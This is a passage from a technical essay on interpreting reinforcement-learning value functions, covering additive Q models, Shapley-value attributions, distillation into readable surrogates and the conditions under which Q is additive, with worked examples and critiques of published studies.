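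In the example with $s_1 = s_2$, any two weights that add up to 2 fit perfectly, so the choice between them depends on the penalty. A penalty on the sum of absolute weights excludes 10 and −8, where the sum is 18, but treats 2 and 0 the same as 1 and 1. Likewise, if two features are identical, the group penalty of KSH-LSPI is the same for one full curve as for two half-sized copies. A penalty on the sum of squares favours the even split, where the sum is 2 instead of 4. A reader could thus see one important feature or two moderately important ones, depending on the penalty.

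Siems and colleagues propose a penalty aimed directly at concurvity. For $p$ features, it is the average absolute correlation between the fitted curves' values:

$$R_\perp = \frac{2}{p(p-1)}\sum_{i<j}\left|\mathrm{Corr}\big(f_i(s_i), f_j(s_j)\big)\right|.$$

For two identical features, this penalty favours putting the whole effect into one. Siems and colleagues tested it on neural additive models trained on the California housing data from 60 random starting points. Without the penalty, the curves for the number of households and the population largely cancelled each other out. With it, both contributions were small, and the importance of each feature varied less between runs. The average test error rose by about 10%, from 0.58 to 0.64. Siems and colleagues describe this as maintaining high accuracy, but the increase could matter in an application.

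The penalty makes the plots more consistent, but it doesn't show which feature is responsible. When two features were identical, the model's choice between them depended on its starting point. When their correlation was 0.9, the model selected the truly predictive one more often, but not always. The penalty also measures only linear correlation. In the example with $s_2 = |s_1|$, it reduced the correlation between the fitted curves from 0.92 to −0.03, even though $s_1$ still determines $s_2$ completely.

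Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, give an example where accuracy barely helps choose between explanations. The outcome depends directly on three of seven features (1, 5 and 6), but feature 5 is roughly the square of feature 3. They fitted neural additive models to three sets of features, with five runs for each set.

| Features in the model | Test error (RMSE) |
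|---|---|
| All seven | 0.521 ± 0.010 |
| 1, 5 and 6 | 0.528 ± 0.012 |
| 1, 3 and 6 | 0.539 ± 0.009 |

The noise in the outcome alone has a standard deviation of 0.5, so all three models are close to the lowest possible error. The third model has a curve for a feature with no direct effect and no curve for feature 5, which does have a direct effect.

Liyanage and Thayasivam (2025), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability*, report a similar case with real data. They retuned a boosted GAM that predicts whether a person has a high income, adding a penalty for predicting high incomes at different rates for men and women. The area under the ROC curve, a standard measure of accuracy, went from 0.929 to 0.928, while the importance of sex fell from 0.44 to 0.14. They conclude that the model relies less on sex. But other features in such data, such as marital status, can carry some of the same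 information, so a flatter curve for sex doesn't prove that the predictions for men and women are more alike.

Zhang and colleagues recommend showing experts several models with nearly equal accuracy rather than one. For an additive Q, experts should also see each model's policy, because two models can fit the log equally well but recommend different actions. Comparing fitting methods is another useful check. *The Quadrilateral Loss* (2026) reports close agreement between the curves from four additive methods on its benchmark, and infers that if two methods disagree where data are plentiful, at least one has not converged. When features are strongly correlated, however, both methods may have converged to different but equally good answers.

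### Curves that belong to one policy

Even with independent features and unlimited data, a component of Q still describes long-run reward under a particular policy. For example, suppose a robot earns 3 points per step of work with good tyres and 2 with worn tyres. A repair takes one step, earns nothing and fixes the tyres permanently. The discount factor is 0.9.

| First action | Tyres | Q if the policy always works | Q if the policy repairs worn tyres |
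|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Good | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| Work | Worn | 20.0 | 26.3 |
| Repair | Worn | 27.0 | 27.0 |

The robot and the rewards are the same under both policies. Under the first, the value of work falls by 10 points between good and worn tyres, because worn tyres subtract a point at every future step. Under the second, it falls by only 3.7 points, because the robot loses one point now and makes a repair at the next step, which subtracts 3 points, discounted to 2.7.

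Policy iteration would turn the first policy into the second, and the advantage of repairing worn tyres over working would fall from 7.0 to 0.7. The 0.7 is only the value lost by delaying the repair one step, since the second policy will repair the tyres next time anyway. The drop doesn't mean that the repair matters less, and the same is true of the shrinking effect of walking in the spine study. A good policy quickly corrects many mistakes, so important actions can look unimportant in its plots.

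Each plot should therefore name its policy. Measuring the overall benefit of repairs requires comparing the two policies from the same starting point. Starting with worn tyres, the first policy has a value of 20 points and the second has a value of 27. A fit with a discount factor of zero is also useful because it estimates the immediate reward, which later actions cannot change. Its curve would show that working with worn tyres reduces the reward by one point under either policy, but it would not show the benefit of repairing them.

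### Large curves that never change a decision

A curve shared by all actions never affects the greedy choice, yet it can dominate a ranking of features by importance. Suppose the delivery robot's state also includes the number of waiting parcels, which contributes −3, 0 or +3 to Q whether the robot works or recharges. More parcels mean more future deliveries in either case. A common measure of a feature's importance is the average absolute height of its centred curve. Applied to this feature and to the earlier charge and distance curves, with all levels equally common, it gives:

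| Feature | Work | Recharge | Work minus recharge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting parcels | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| Charge | 1.33 | 0.20 | 1.13 |
| Distance | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

Waiting parcels are the most important feature for predicting Q under either action, but they are irrelevant to the choice between the two actions. Software written for ordinary prediction would rank them first. Computing importance from the differences between actions fixes this. With three or more actions, one can subtract a feature's average curve over all actions from its curve for each action. This changes every action's Q by the same amount in any given state, so the greedy choice stays the same.

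When two actions have nearly equal values, even a small difference in a feature's contributions to them can change which one is recommended. One can measure a feature's effect on decisions by setting its contribution to zero and counting how many recommendations change.

### Thin data and confidence bands

Plotting software draws a curve across a feature's whole range, including stretches with hardly any records. In those stretches, the shape depends mostly on the method. KSH-LSPI's penalty pulls the curve towards zero, boosted trees stay flat beyond their last split, and a small neural network may continue upwards or downwards.

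Emedom-Nnamdi and colleagues shaded the density of each feature in their simulation, which helps with main effects. A heatmap of two features needs their joint density, because the robot's log may contain many records at 20% charge and many at five aisles from the charger, but none with both. It is safer to leave cells without records blank. The records should also be counted separately for each action, because the old controller may have visited a state often but almost always chosen the same action there.

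Confidence bands would show how uncertain a curve is where there are some data. The bands that Lu, Kolar and Liu (2020) developed for additive regression don't apply directly to Q, because the target for Q contains an estimate of Q at the next state. An error in that estimate therefore enters the target and affects the next estimate.

The earlier model with only a constant estimates Q by dividing the average reward by $1-\gamma$. Suppose there are 100 independent rewards with a standard deviation of 2, so the average has a standard error of 0.2. Ordinary regression software fitted to the final targets will also report a standard error of 0.2 for Q, because adding the same estimate to every reward doesn't change their spread. The correct standard error is 0.4 at $\gamma = 0.5$ and 2.0 at $\gamma = 0.9$, where the 95% interval should be about ±4 instead of ±0.4.

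The same calculation works for a model with many coefficients. Let $\beta^*$ be the coefficients that unlimited data would give, and let $\delta_i$ be the gap between the Bellman target and the model's value for record $i$ at those coefficients. Without a penalty, the estimate $\hat\beta$ solves $A_z\hat\beta = b_z$, and subtracting $A_z\beta^*$ from both sides gives

$$\hat\beta - \beta^* = A_z^{-1}\sum_i w_i\,\phi_i\,\delta_i,$$

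where $w_i$ is the record's kernel weight and $\phi_i$ its row of $\Phi$. In regression, $A_z$ would be $\Phi^TW_z\Phi$. Here it is $\Phi^TW_z(\Phi-\gamma\Phi')$, and Emedom-Nnamdi and colleagues warn that it can become singular as $\gamma$ rises. Errors in the sum then become much larger errors in the coefficients. An interval for Q needs this matrix in place of the regression one.

That correction is still not enough for KSH-LSPI. Its group penalty shrinks the coefficients, so they no longer solve the equation above. The intervals would also be centred on the fixed point of the projected operator, which can differ from the true Q. In the two-step delivery example, the interval for the value of position B would narrow around 1.25 as the data grew, although the true value is 1. If the policy is learned from the same records, chance errors that make an action look good also make the policy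 choose it. Using one group of patients to find the policy and another to evaluate it would avoid this last problem.

A band for a whole curve also has to be wider than separate intervals for single points. If the estimates at 20 grid points were independent, separate 95% intervals would all contain the true values only 36% of the time. For choosing between two actions, the band should cover the difference between their curves. Comparing a separate band for each curve doesn't give this band, because the targets for both actions use the same estimates of later values, so the errors in the two curves can be correlated.

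Zhang and colleagues note that most neural additive models have no built-in measure of uncertainty, so researchers often train several copies instead. Copies that differ only in their starting points, like the 60 housing models, show how much the curves vary between training runs, but not how they would change with a new sample of houses or patients.

### Do doctors read the plots correctly?

Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues tested whether doctors can review an additive model before a hospital uses it (*An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions*, 2020). The model uses the mean and standard deviation of 17 measurements, such as respiratory rate, from a patient's first 48 hours in intensive care to estimate the risk of death in hospital. It has 34 curves and 34 heatmaps.

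Four doctors with a scientific background, four specialists and four residents took part, all from one department at University Hospital Münster. After a ten-minute video, each reviewed four curves and four heatmaps. Half of the plots agreed with medical knowledge and half contradicted it. The doctors read off values, judged three to five yes-or-no statements per plot, such as that 35 breaths per minute carries a lower risk than 30, and decided whether to keep each plot in the model. They could use an interactive version of the plots throughout.

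The twelve doctors judged 83% of the 360 statements correctly. Guessing would give 50%, so this score would be expected if they knew about two thirds of the answers and guessed the rest. On average, each doctor got about five of 30 statements wrong, yet when asked how sure they were that they understood a plot, their median answer was "certain". The reported margin of ±0.02 matches the standard error for 360 independent answers, but these came from only twelve people, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

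Uneven bin widths, complicated shapes, weak effects and outliers made the plots harder to read. Hegselmann and colleagues conclude that interpretability depends on the particular functions a model learns, so a good result for one additive model doesn't mean that all of them are interpretable.

The doctors also disagreed about which plots contradicted medical knowledge and should be removed. Hegselmann and colleagues had expected this, because the question leaves much room for interpretation. But removing implausible terms is one of the main reasons to inspect a model, and reading an implausible curve correctly is only useful if reviewers can also agree on what to do about it. Hegselmann and colleagues cite the pneumonia model of Caruana and colleagues, which associated a history of asthma with a lower risk of death, contrary to medical evidence.

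The study concerned a risk score, which has one function per feature or pair. A doctor reviewing an additive Q would have to compare functions across actions and remember that they describe discounted future reward under a stated policy. A more relevant test would show readers all the plots and ask them to predict the recommendation for a given patient. It should include data scientists as well as doctors, because data scientists would normally check the model first.

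## Can a neural value function be explained by feature after training instead?

The models discussed so far are additive from the start, but one can instead train an ordinary neural network and explain it afterwards. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, calls an explanation intrinsic if the policy is readable by design and post-hoc if it comes after training. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, favour post-hoc explanation because readable models often can't represent as much as neural networks. Some post-hoc methods divide each output of the network among the features, and others train a second, readable model to imitate the network.

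### The Shapley value

The most common rule for dividing an output comes from the theory of cooperative games. A game assigns a payoff $v(C)$ to every group of players $C$. The *Shapley value* of a player is the average amount by which the payoff rises when that player joins, over all the orders in which the players could arrive:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\big].$$

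Here $F$ is the set of all $n$ players, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of $C$ arrive before player $i$. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) gives the example of a 100-seat parliament in which two parties hold 49 seats each and a third holds 2. Any two parties can pass a vote but none can alone, so the second party to join always decides the result. Each party is second in a third of the orders, so all three have a Shapley value of 1/3 despite their different sizes.

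The Shapley value is the only rule for dividing credit among players that meets four conditions. The credits add up to the total gain, players who always add the same amount get the same credit, and a player who never adds anything gets none. Finally, if a game is a weighted sum of two games, each player's credit is the same weighted sum of their credits in those two games.

To explain a prediction, we treat the features as players and let $v(C)$ be the model's average output given only the features in $C$. An example is the earlier function $2s_1s_2$ at $s_1 = s_2 = 1$, with independent features that are each equally likely to be 0 or 1.

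| Known features | Average output |
|---|---|
| None | ½ |
| $s_1$ only | 1 |
| $s_2$ only | 1 |
| Both | 2 |

Learning $s_1$ raises the average by ½ if it is learned first and by 1 if it is learned second, so its Shapley value is the mean of the two, ¾. By symmetry $s_2$ also gets ¾, and the two Shapley values add up to the full rise from ½ to 2.

### How attributions relate to components

In the functional ANOVA decomposition of the same function, the main effect of $s_1$ at this point is ½ and the pairwise term is ½. The Shapley value is the main effect plus half of the pairwise term, ½ + ¼ = ¾. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) derives the general pattern for three independent features:

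$$\phi_1 = f_1 + \tfrac12 f_{12} + \tfrac12 f_{13} + \tfrac13 f_{123}.$$

SHAP is a widely used software package for computing Shapley values, which split each component of Q equally among its features. If Q has only main effects, each component has one feature, so each feature's Shapley value is its centred curve, as *Computing SHAP Efficiently Using Model Structure Information* (2023) points out. Plotting a feature's Shapley values against the feature over many states would therefore reproduce the additive model's own plot. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (2026) compares estimated main effects with SHAP explanations on several datasets and model types and reports strong overall agreement.

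When features interact, the same feature value can receive different attributions. At $s_1 = 1$ and $s_2 = 0$, the pairwise term is −½ and the Shapley value of $s_1$ is ¼ instead of ¾. A plot of the attributions against $s_1$ would have points at both ¼ and ¾ for $s_1 = 1$. This spread shows that $s_1$ interacts with other features, but in a model with many features it doesn't show which ones.

Splitting the interaction can also hide why a decision changed. At 20% charge, the warehouse robot with the pairwise term keeps working if it is one aisle from the charger and recharges if it is five aisles away. The Shapley values below weight all levels of charge and distance equally, as in the original tables.

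| Work minus recharge, at 20% charge | One aisle | Five aisles |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | +1.6 | +1.6 |
| Main effect of charge | −1.7 | −1.7 |
| Main effect of distance | −0.3 | +0.3 |
| Pairwise term | +0.8 | −0.8 |
| Total | +0.4 | −0.6 |
| Shapley value of charge | −1.3 | −2.1 |
| Shapley value of distance | +0.1 | −0.1 |

The two states differ only in distance, and that difference reverses the decision. Yet the Shapley value of distance is close to zero in both states, because its main effect nearly cancels its half of the interaction. Most of the change appears in the Shapley value of charge, even though charge is the same in both states. Someone who compared the two explanations would probably conclude that the battery's charge reversed the decision.

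More detailed attributions avoid this. *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (2022) describes n-Shapley values, which report interactions among up to $n$ features separately. Another option is to apply the functional ANOVA decomposition to the network's own Q, where the variance of each component measures its strength, as *PDD-SHAP* (2022) explains. For $2s_1s_2$, the two main effects and the pairwise term each have a variance of ¼, so the main-effect plots account for two thirds of the variance in the output. An analyst who plots a network's main effects should report this share, because the plots omit the rest of the network's behaviour.

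*InstaSHAP* (2025) notes that the clean split of the variance breaks down if the features are correlated. Correlation also makes the Shapley value depend on how one fills in the unknown features. Suppose the model's output is just $s_1$, but $s_2$ always equals $s_1$ in the data. At $s_1 = s_2 = 1$, drawing each unknown feature without regard to the known one gives all the credit, ½, to $s_1$. Drawing the unknown feature from records that match the known one gives each feature ¼, because either one reveals the output.

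The first choice, called marginal, always returns the centred curves of a purely additive Q, even when features are correlated, whereas the second, called conditional, may not. But the marginal choice feeds the network combinations of feature values that may never occur. Beechey and colleagues mainly use the conditional choice because a policy's output in an impossible state is hard to interpret.

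### Predictions, behaviour and outcomes

Earlier researchers had applied SHAP to policies and value functions without working out what the results meant. Beechey and colleagues (2023) showed that attributions for a value function don't measure how much a feature helps the agent.

Their example is a grid with four squares in two rows. Each move costs one point, reaching the goal earns ten, and there is no discounting. Moving north is the best action everywhere, and it is worth 8 in the row farther from the goal and 9 in the nearer row. The average across the squares is 8.5. Learning that the agent is in the farther row lowers this to 8, so the row gets a Shapley value of −0.5. But the agent would go north and earn 8 even without knowing its row, so the row contributes nothing to its performance.

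An additive model has the same limitation. In this grid, the value of moving north is exactly 8.5 plus a main effect of −0.5 or +0.5 for the row, and a fitted curve would show that effect. Any explanation of Q describes how a feature predicts future reward, whether or not the agent needs the feature. Comparing actions helps somewhat. If a sideways move only wastes a step, it is worth one point less than going north in either row, so the difference between the two actions has no row effect.

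Conversely, features that the player needs can get no credit. In noughts and crosses against a perfect opponent, a perfect player always draws, so every state it reaches has a value of zero and no square gets any credit. Yet if the opponent has two marks in a line, the player must see them to block. This example uses the value of the state under the best policy. The Q-values differ between actions, because failing to block loses the game.

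The framework, called Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning (SVERL), therefore uses a separate game for each question. In the 2025 version, $v(C)$ is one of three quantities:

- For a *prediction*, it is the average estimated value over the states that match the known features.
- For *behaviour*, it is the average probability of choosing a given action in those states.
- For an *outcome*, it is the return the agent would actually earn if it saw only the features in $C$ whenever it was in the current state, and everything elsewhere. With some features hidden, it chooses actions with the averaged probabilities from the behaviour game.

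Beechey and colleagues illustrate the difference with a vehicle that follows road signs. At the first junction, the sign points right and gives a distance of 10 miles, but the route to the left is just as short. At the second, the sign points left and gives a distance of 2 miles, and turning right would take the vehicle off the map. The rewards are the same as in the grid.

| Junction | Quantity explained | Direction | Distance |
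|---|---|---|---|
| First | Probability of the turn taken | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| First | Return earned | 0 | 0 |
| First | Predicted return | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Second | Probability of the turn taken | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Second | Return earned | +2.5 | +2.5 |
| Second | Predicted return | +0.25 | +0.25 |

At the second junction, the vehicle earns 9 if it turns left and −1 if it turns right. Without the sign, it would turn left or right with equal probability and earn 4 on average, so the sign is worth 5 points, split between its two parts. At the first junction, the sign determines the turn but makes no difference to the return.

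The equal split comes from the conditional method. On this route, either the arrow or the distance identifies the junction, so both get credit even if the vehicle's program reads only the arrow. For a vehicle that is known to ignore the distance and turns at random without an arrow, Beechey and colleagues calculate a contribution of 0.5 for the arrow and zero for the distance. Someone checking whether a policy uses a forbidden feature, such as a patient's race, would need to know which method produced the numbers.

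Outcome attributions can reveal effects that no plot of Q shows. In the taxi task, before the passenger is on board, knowing the destination lowers performance. If the agent knows the destination but not the passenger's location, it is more likely to drive to the destination first.

They also require a lot of computation. An exact calculation covers every subset of the features: 512 for the nine features of the spine study and 65,536 for the 16 squares of a small Minesweeper board. Beechey and colleagues describe that board, with about 175,000 states, as close to the limit of what is feasible. Sampling reduces the work, but the method still has to estimate which states match each set of known features. It also has to determine how much reward the agent would get with features hidden. A simulator makes this easy, but with a fixed log of patient data, each case requires an off-policy evaluation.

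### Fitting a readable model to a trained agent

A readable model that imitates a network is called a surrogate, and fitting it is called distillation. Saulières' survey lists 34 papers that fit surrogates to policies, half of them using decision trees, and 54 that learn a readable policy directly. It has no separate category for additive models.

In *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Policies for Interpretable Robot Locomotion*, Acero and Li (2024) fitted additive surrogates to networks that control a four-legged robot. The surrogates are *explainable boosting machines*, boosted trees restricted to main effects and optional pairwise terms. They predict the robot's target joint positions from its measurements. For each of four gaits, Acero and Li trained a network on 205 hours of simulated walking and distilled it with ten minutes of simulation.

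Recording the network and copying its actions tends to fail, because small errors take the robot into states that the recording doesn't contain. Acero and Li therefore let the surrogate control the robot for part of the time and recorded what the network would have done in each state. The network made every move at first and only every eighth move by the end. Without this handover, the gaits were unstable.

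On held-out data, the explainable boosting machines explained between 96% and 99% of the variance in the network's actions. Boosted trees without the restriction to one or two features per term explained slightly less, 95% to 99%, and short formulas found by symbolic regression explained only 66% to 73%. When the explainable boosting machines controlled the simulated robot alone, they earned about 3% more reward than the network for trotting, 2% more for pacing and nearly 7% more for bounding. A copy can only beat the original if the original wasn't optimal, so these gains may be due more to the networks' shortcomings than to the strengths of additive models. Still, the restriction evidently didn't reduce accuracy or reward much here.

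These models are less impressive as explanations. In the unrestricted boosted trees, the most important input for most joints was one of the robot's own previous commands. The controller issues 50 commands per second, so consecutive commands are similar. A curve for the previous command therefore predicts the next one well, but it doesn't show which events make the robot change its movement.

In *From Explainability to Interpretability*, Li, Siddique and Cao (2025) used Shapley values to build the surrogate. They trained agents with DQN, PPO and A2C, which, like PPO, trains a policy network alongside a value network. For each visited state, they computed every feature's Shapley value for the chosen action. They grouped states with similar attributions, one group per action, then found states on the border between two groups and fitted a straight boundary through them.

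In CartPole, where a cart must keep a pole upright, one resulting rule is to push left if

$$-0.5x - 0.687\dot{x} - 1.09\theta - \dot{\theta} - 0.018 > 0,$$

and right otherwise. Here $x$ is the cart's position, $\theta$ the pole's angle, and a dot marks a speed. The rule is additive, with one weight per feature, and it makes sense: if the pole leans or falls to the right, the cart moves right. The rules for all three agents earned the maximum of 500 points in ten test episodes. On Mountain Car, the rules derived from PPO and A2C beat their networks, and the one derived from DQN did slightly worse.

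The printed Mountain Car rule for A2C is to accelerate left if $0.003x - \dot{x} - 0.12 > 0$. In the standard version of the task, the speed never exceeds 0.07, so this condition is never true and the car would always accelerate right, which can't get it up the hill. The PPO rule has the same problem. Li and colleagues probably rescaled the features for these agents, but the paper doesn't give the scale, and without it a reader can't apply or interpret the rules correctly.

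*ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) extended this work to tasks with more than two actions and to video games. It also computes Shapley values, but uses them only to describe the network. The surrogates are a decision tree, a linear regression and a logistic regression, each fitted directly to the states the network visited and the actions it chose. For the video games, a neural network first condenses the images into 16 features. The table shows each surrogate's return as a percentage of the original network's.

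| Task | Network | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | PPO | about 100 | 74.1 | 64.3 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | DQN | about 100 | 87.1 | 41.9 |
| Road Runner | PPO | 102.7 | 107.0 | about 0 |
| Road Runner | DQN | 98.9 | 90.5 | about 0 |
| Lunar lander | PPO | 81.8 | 99.1 | −258.1 |
| Lunar lander | DQN | 45.6 | 198.4 | −1,471.0 |
| Lunar lander | A2C | 55.0 | 44.9 | −598.8 |

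In the two video games, the A2C network always chose the same action, so copying it was trivial.

The failure of linear regression is not evidence against additive models, because the regression predicts the action's number and rounds it. In lunar lander, action 1 fires the left engine, 2 the main engine and 3 the right engine, so a model that is undecided between left and right fires the main engine. Logistic regression avoids this by computing a separate weighted sum of the features for each action and choosing the action with the highest sum. A greedy policy for a linear Q has the same form, but the sums in logistic regression don't estimate future reward. On lunar lander, logistic regression kept 99% of the PPO network's return. The 198% for DQN is mostly due to the original network's poor performance.

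The decision trees are harder to judge. Qian and colleagues print versions cut down to three levels but report returns for the full trees, so the trees a person can read are not the ones that produced those returns. In the video games, the trees also split on features with no stated meaning. For example, one split tests whether feature 13 is at most 0.81.

The researchers asked 50 people to work out which action a Ms. Pac-Man decision tree gives in each of four states. The questions in the appendix give values only for features 2, 4 and 12, but the printed tree starts with feature 13, so the participants may have seen a different tree. In any case, people can follow a tree's branches correctly without understanding why the agent acts as it does.

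Agreement with the network was also a poor substitute for measuring return. For the DQN lander, the tree chose the same action as the network in 78% of states and logistic regression did so in 73%, but the tree earned less than a quarter of logistic regression's return. A few wrong actions close to the ground can reduce return more than many in mid-air.

### Comparing the approaches

The plots of an additive Q describe the whole model and determine the action in every state, whereas a Shapley value explains one output in one state. Li and colleagues argue that even many Shapley explanations don't let a user reproduce or predict an agent's behaviour. These explanations can also obscure an interaction, as the robot example shows.

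However, attribution can't reduce the agent's return, because the network still makes every decision. Requiring Q to be additive can lead to worse decisions if the true Q has strong interactions, and the plots will then exactly describe a poor model. Attribution is also the only choice if nobody can retrain or replace an existing network.

How well a surrogate's plots explain decisions depends on which model makes those decisions. If the surrogate replaces the network, its plots are as complete as those of any additive model, and testing it in simulation shows how much return is lost. If the network still makes the decisions, the surrogate's plots are wrong wherever the two models disagree, which was in 22% of states for the DQN lander's tree. Acero and Li also had to let the unfinished surrogate act to collect suitable data, which is harmless in a simulator but would not be with hospital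 patients.

All three of these distillation methods imitate actions, so their terms explain what the agent does but not how much reward it expects. One could get curves for value by fitting an additive model to the network's Q instead, which is ordinary regression because the trained network provides fixed targets. But a model could fit Q closely and still be useless for choosing actions. Suppose the Q-values of two actions share a component with a variance of 100, while the difference between them averages zero, has a variance of 1 and is unrelated to the shared component. A surrogate that captured only the shared component would explain 99.75% of the variance in each Q without indicating which action is better. Fitting the surrogate to the difference between the network's two Q-values would reveal the problem.

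## When is the true value function additive, and what is lost when it is not?

An additive surrogate can copy a network's Q closely only if that Q is close to a sum of per-feature terms. Similarly, an additive model trained on logged data can fit the true Q closely only if the true Q is close to such a sum. Whether it is depends on the reward, how the features change over time, and the policy.

### Conditions that guarantee a sum

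Suppose a problem has three properties:

- The reward is a sum of terms that each depend on one feature and the action: $R(s,a) = \sum_j r_j(s_j,a)$.
- The probabilities of a feature's next value depend only on its current value and the action.
- The policy ignores the state. It takes action $a$ with a fixed probability $p(a)$.

Then $Q^\pi$ is a sum of main effects. The proof starts from $Q_0 = 0$ and applies the Bellman equation repeatedly. Zero is trivially a sum of main effects. If $Q_k(s,a) = \sum_j f_j^{(k)}(s_j,a)$ after $k$ rounds, the next round gives

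$$Q_{k+1}(s,a) = \sum_j r_j(s_j,a) + \gamma\,E\Big[\sum_{a'} p(a') \sum_j f_j^{(k)}(s_j',a') \,\Big|\, s,a\Big].$$

The expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, so

$$Q_{k+1}(s,a) = \sum_j \Big( r_j(s_j,a) + \gamma \sum_{a'} p(a')\, E\big[f_j^{(k)}(s_j',a') \,\big|\, s_j,a\big] \Big).$$

Each bracket depends on one feature and the action, so $Q_{k+1}$ is again a sum of main effects. Every round multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, so $Q_k$ converges to $Q^\pi$, which must also be a sum of main effects.

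The proof doesn't require the features to be independent, because correlation doesn't affect the expectation of a sum. For example, a cold day can both drain the robot's battery and slow its wheels. But the policy's action probabilities must not depend on the state. If the probability of $a'$ depended on $s_2'$, multiplying it by $f_1^{(k)}(s_1',a')$ would give a term that depends on both features.

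Chen and Peng (2025), in *Multi-agent Markov Entanglement*, prove a similar theorem for teams in which each agent has its own state, action and reward. They call two agents separable if their joint transition matrix is a weighted sum of matrices in which the agents move independently, with weights that add to 1. The team's Q is then exactly the sum of the agents' own Qs. For example, a ride-hailing platform might toss a coin to decide which of two drivers gets each order. The drivers' actions are linked, since exactly one of them drives, but the transition matrix is half "A drives, B waits" and half the reverse, so Q is still exactly additive. Features that move independently given the action are also separable in this sense if we treat each one as an agent that receives a copy of the common action.

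Chen and Peng also prove that, conversely, the agents must be separable if the split works for every choice of local rewards and each agent's term depends only on that agent's reward. For features, dropping the second requirement gives a broader condition. With finitely many states and $\gamma > 0$, $Q^\pi$ is additive for every additive reward if and only if $E[f(s_j',a') \mid s,a]$ is additive in the current features for every one-feature function $f$.

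The "if" part follows from the same induction. For the "only if" part, different rewards give different Qs, so the additive rewards produce a set of Qs with the same dimension as the set of additive functions. Every additive function is therefore the Q of some additive reward $R$. By the Bellman equation, its expected value at the next step is $(Q - R)/\gamma$, which is also additive.

This condition lets features influence one another in a limited way. Suppose $s_1'$, the next value of $s_1$, is a copy of either $s_1$ or $s_2$, with equal probability. The expected value of $f(s_1')$ is then $\tfrac12 f(s_1) + \tfrac12 f(s_2)$, which is still a sum of single-feature functions.

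### Additive rewards are not enough

Suppose each robot in a fleet has two permanent features. A strong motor gives $s_1 = 1$ and a large battery gives $s_2 = 1$; each feature is 0 otherwise. Working earns $s_1$ points per step and idling earns nothing, so the reward is additive. Under the policy, a robot works only if it has a large battery.

From the next step onwards, a robot with both parts earns one point per step and every other robot earns nothing. Hence

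$$Q^\pi(s,\text{work}) = s_1 + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,s_1s_2, \qquad Q^\pi(s,\text{idle}) = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,s_1s_2.$$

The coefficient of the product is 1 at $\gamma = 0.5$, 9 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 99 at $\gamma = 0.99$. The battery has no effect on the reward or on the motor. It interacts with the motor in the value function only because the policy uses it to decide which robots work.

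This contradicts the claim by Emedom-Nnamdi and colleagues, in the KSH-LSPI paper, that an additive reward makes Q additive in the same features for any policy. Their derivation first splits Q into one expected sum for each part of the reward, which is always valid. It then writes the first sum as $U_1(s_1,a)$, as if it depended on no feature except the first. But the policy may use every feature to choose later actions, and those actions can affect the sum. In the fleet, the whole reward comes from the motor, yet its discounted sum depends on the battery.

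The error does not affect their test of the estimated curves, because that simulation has all three properties listed above. It does matter for policy iteration, because a greedy policy based on two curves usually depends on both features, so the true Q in the next round generally contains an interaction between them. It also matters for the patient data, because people probably decide how much to walk partly by how they feel.

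The pairwise terms of KSH-LSPI make the model's form exact when the reward is additive, the features move independently given the action, and the policy depends only on the candidate variable $x$. The same induction then applies to functions of the form $\sum_j f_j(s_j,x,a)$, because the next values of $s_j$ and $x$ depend only on their current values and the action. For example, if patients decided whether to exceed their baseline only by the number of days since surgery, that number would be the right candidate variable. A policy that also used their age could create interactions that the model leaves out.

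For Q to be additive under every policy, the transitions need much more structure. Yang and Wang (2019), in *Sample-Optimal Parametric Q-Learning Using Linearly Additive Features*, study problems in which

$$P(s' \mid s,a) = \sum_k \phi_k(s,a)\,\psi_k(s').$$

Substituting this into the Bellman equation gives

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_k \phi_k(s,a) \Big[\sum_{s'} \psi_k(s')\,V^\pi(s')\Big],$$

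where $V^\pi(s')$ is the value of following the policy from $s'$. The policy affects only the numbers in square brackets. If each $\phi_k$ depends on one state feature and the action, and the reward is additive, Q is therefore additive whatever the policy does.

Few real systems are likely to meet this condition. It would hold if one feature were picked at random at each step, and that feature and the action alone determined the probabilities of the entire next state. When two features change independently, the probability of the next state is a product, $P(s_1' \mid s_1,a)\,P(s_2' \mid s_2,a)$. This product is additive in the current features only if at most one feature's next value depends on its current value. Charge and distance would violate the condition, as would almost any two measurements of a recovering patient.

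### Choosing the best action creates interactions

The optimal policy depends on the state, and this dependence usually creates interactions between features. Suppose the robots' features are still permanent, but working now earns $s_1 + s_2 - 1$, which is one point for each good part minus one point for running. Idling still earns nothing, and the discount factor is 0.5.

A robot with both parts should always work, earning one point per step for a total of $1/(1-0.5) = 2$. A robot with one part earns nothing whether it works or idles, and a robot with neither should idle, which also earns nothing. The optimal value is therefore $2s_1s_2$. Both actions have additive rewards, but taking the larger reward in each state creates the product.

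We worked out this function's ANOVA decomposition earlier. If all four types of robot are equally common, its best additive fit is $s_1 + s_2 - \tfrac12$.

| $s_1$ | $s_2$ | Optimal value | Best additive fit | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | −0.5 |

The mean squared error is 1/4, so the fit misses a third of the variance.

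An additive fit can miss all of the variation in the true value function. Suppose the robot has a third action, light duty, which earns $1 - s_1 - s_2$ because heavy parts get in the way. A robot with neither part can now earn one point per step, and the optimal value is 2 if the features are equal and 0 if they differ. Averaged over the other feature, the value is 1 whether a given feature is 0 or 1, so both main effects are zero and the best additive fit is 1 for every robot.

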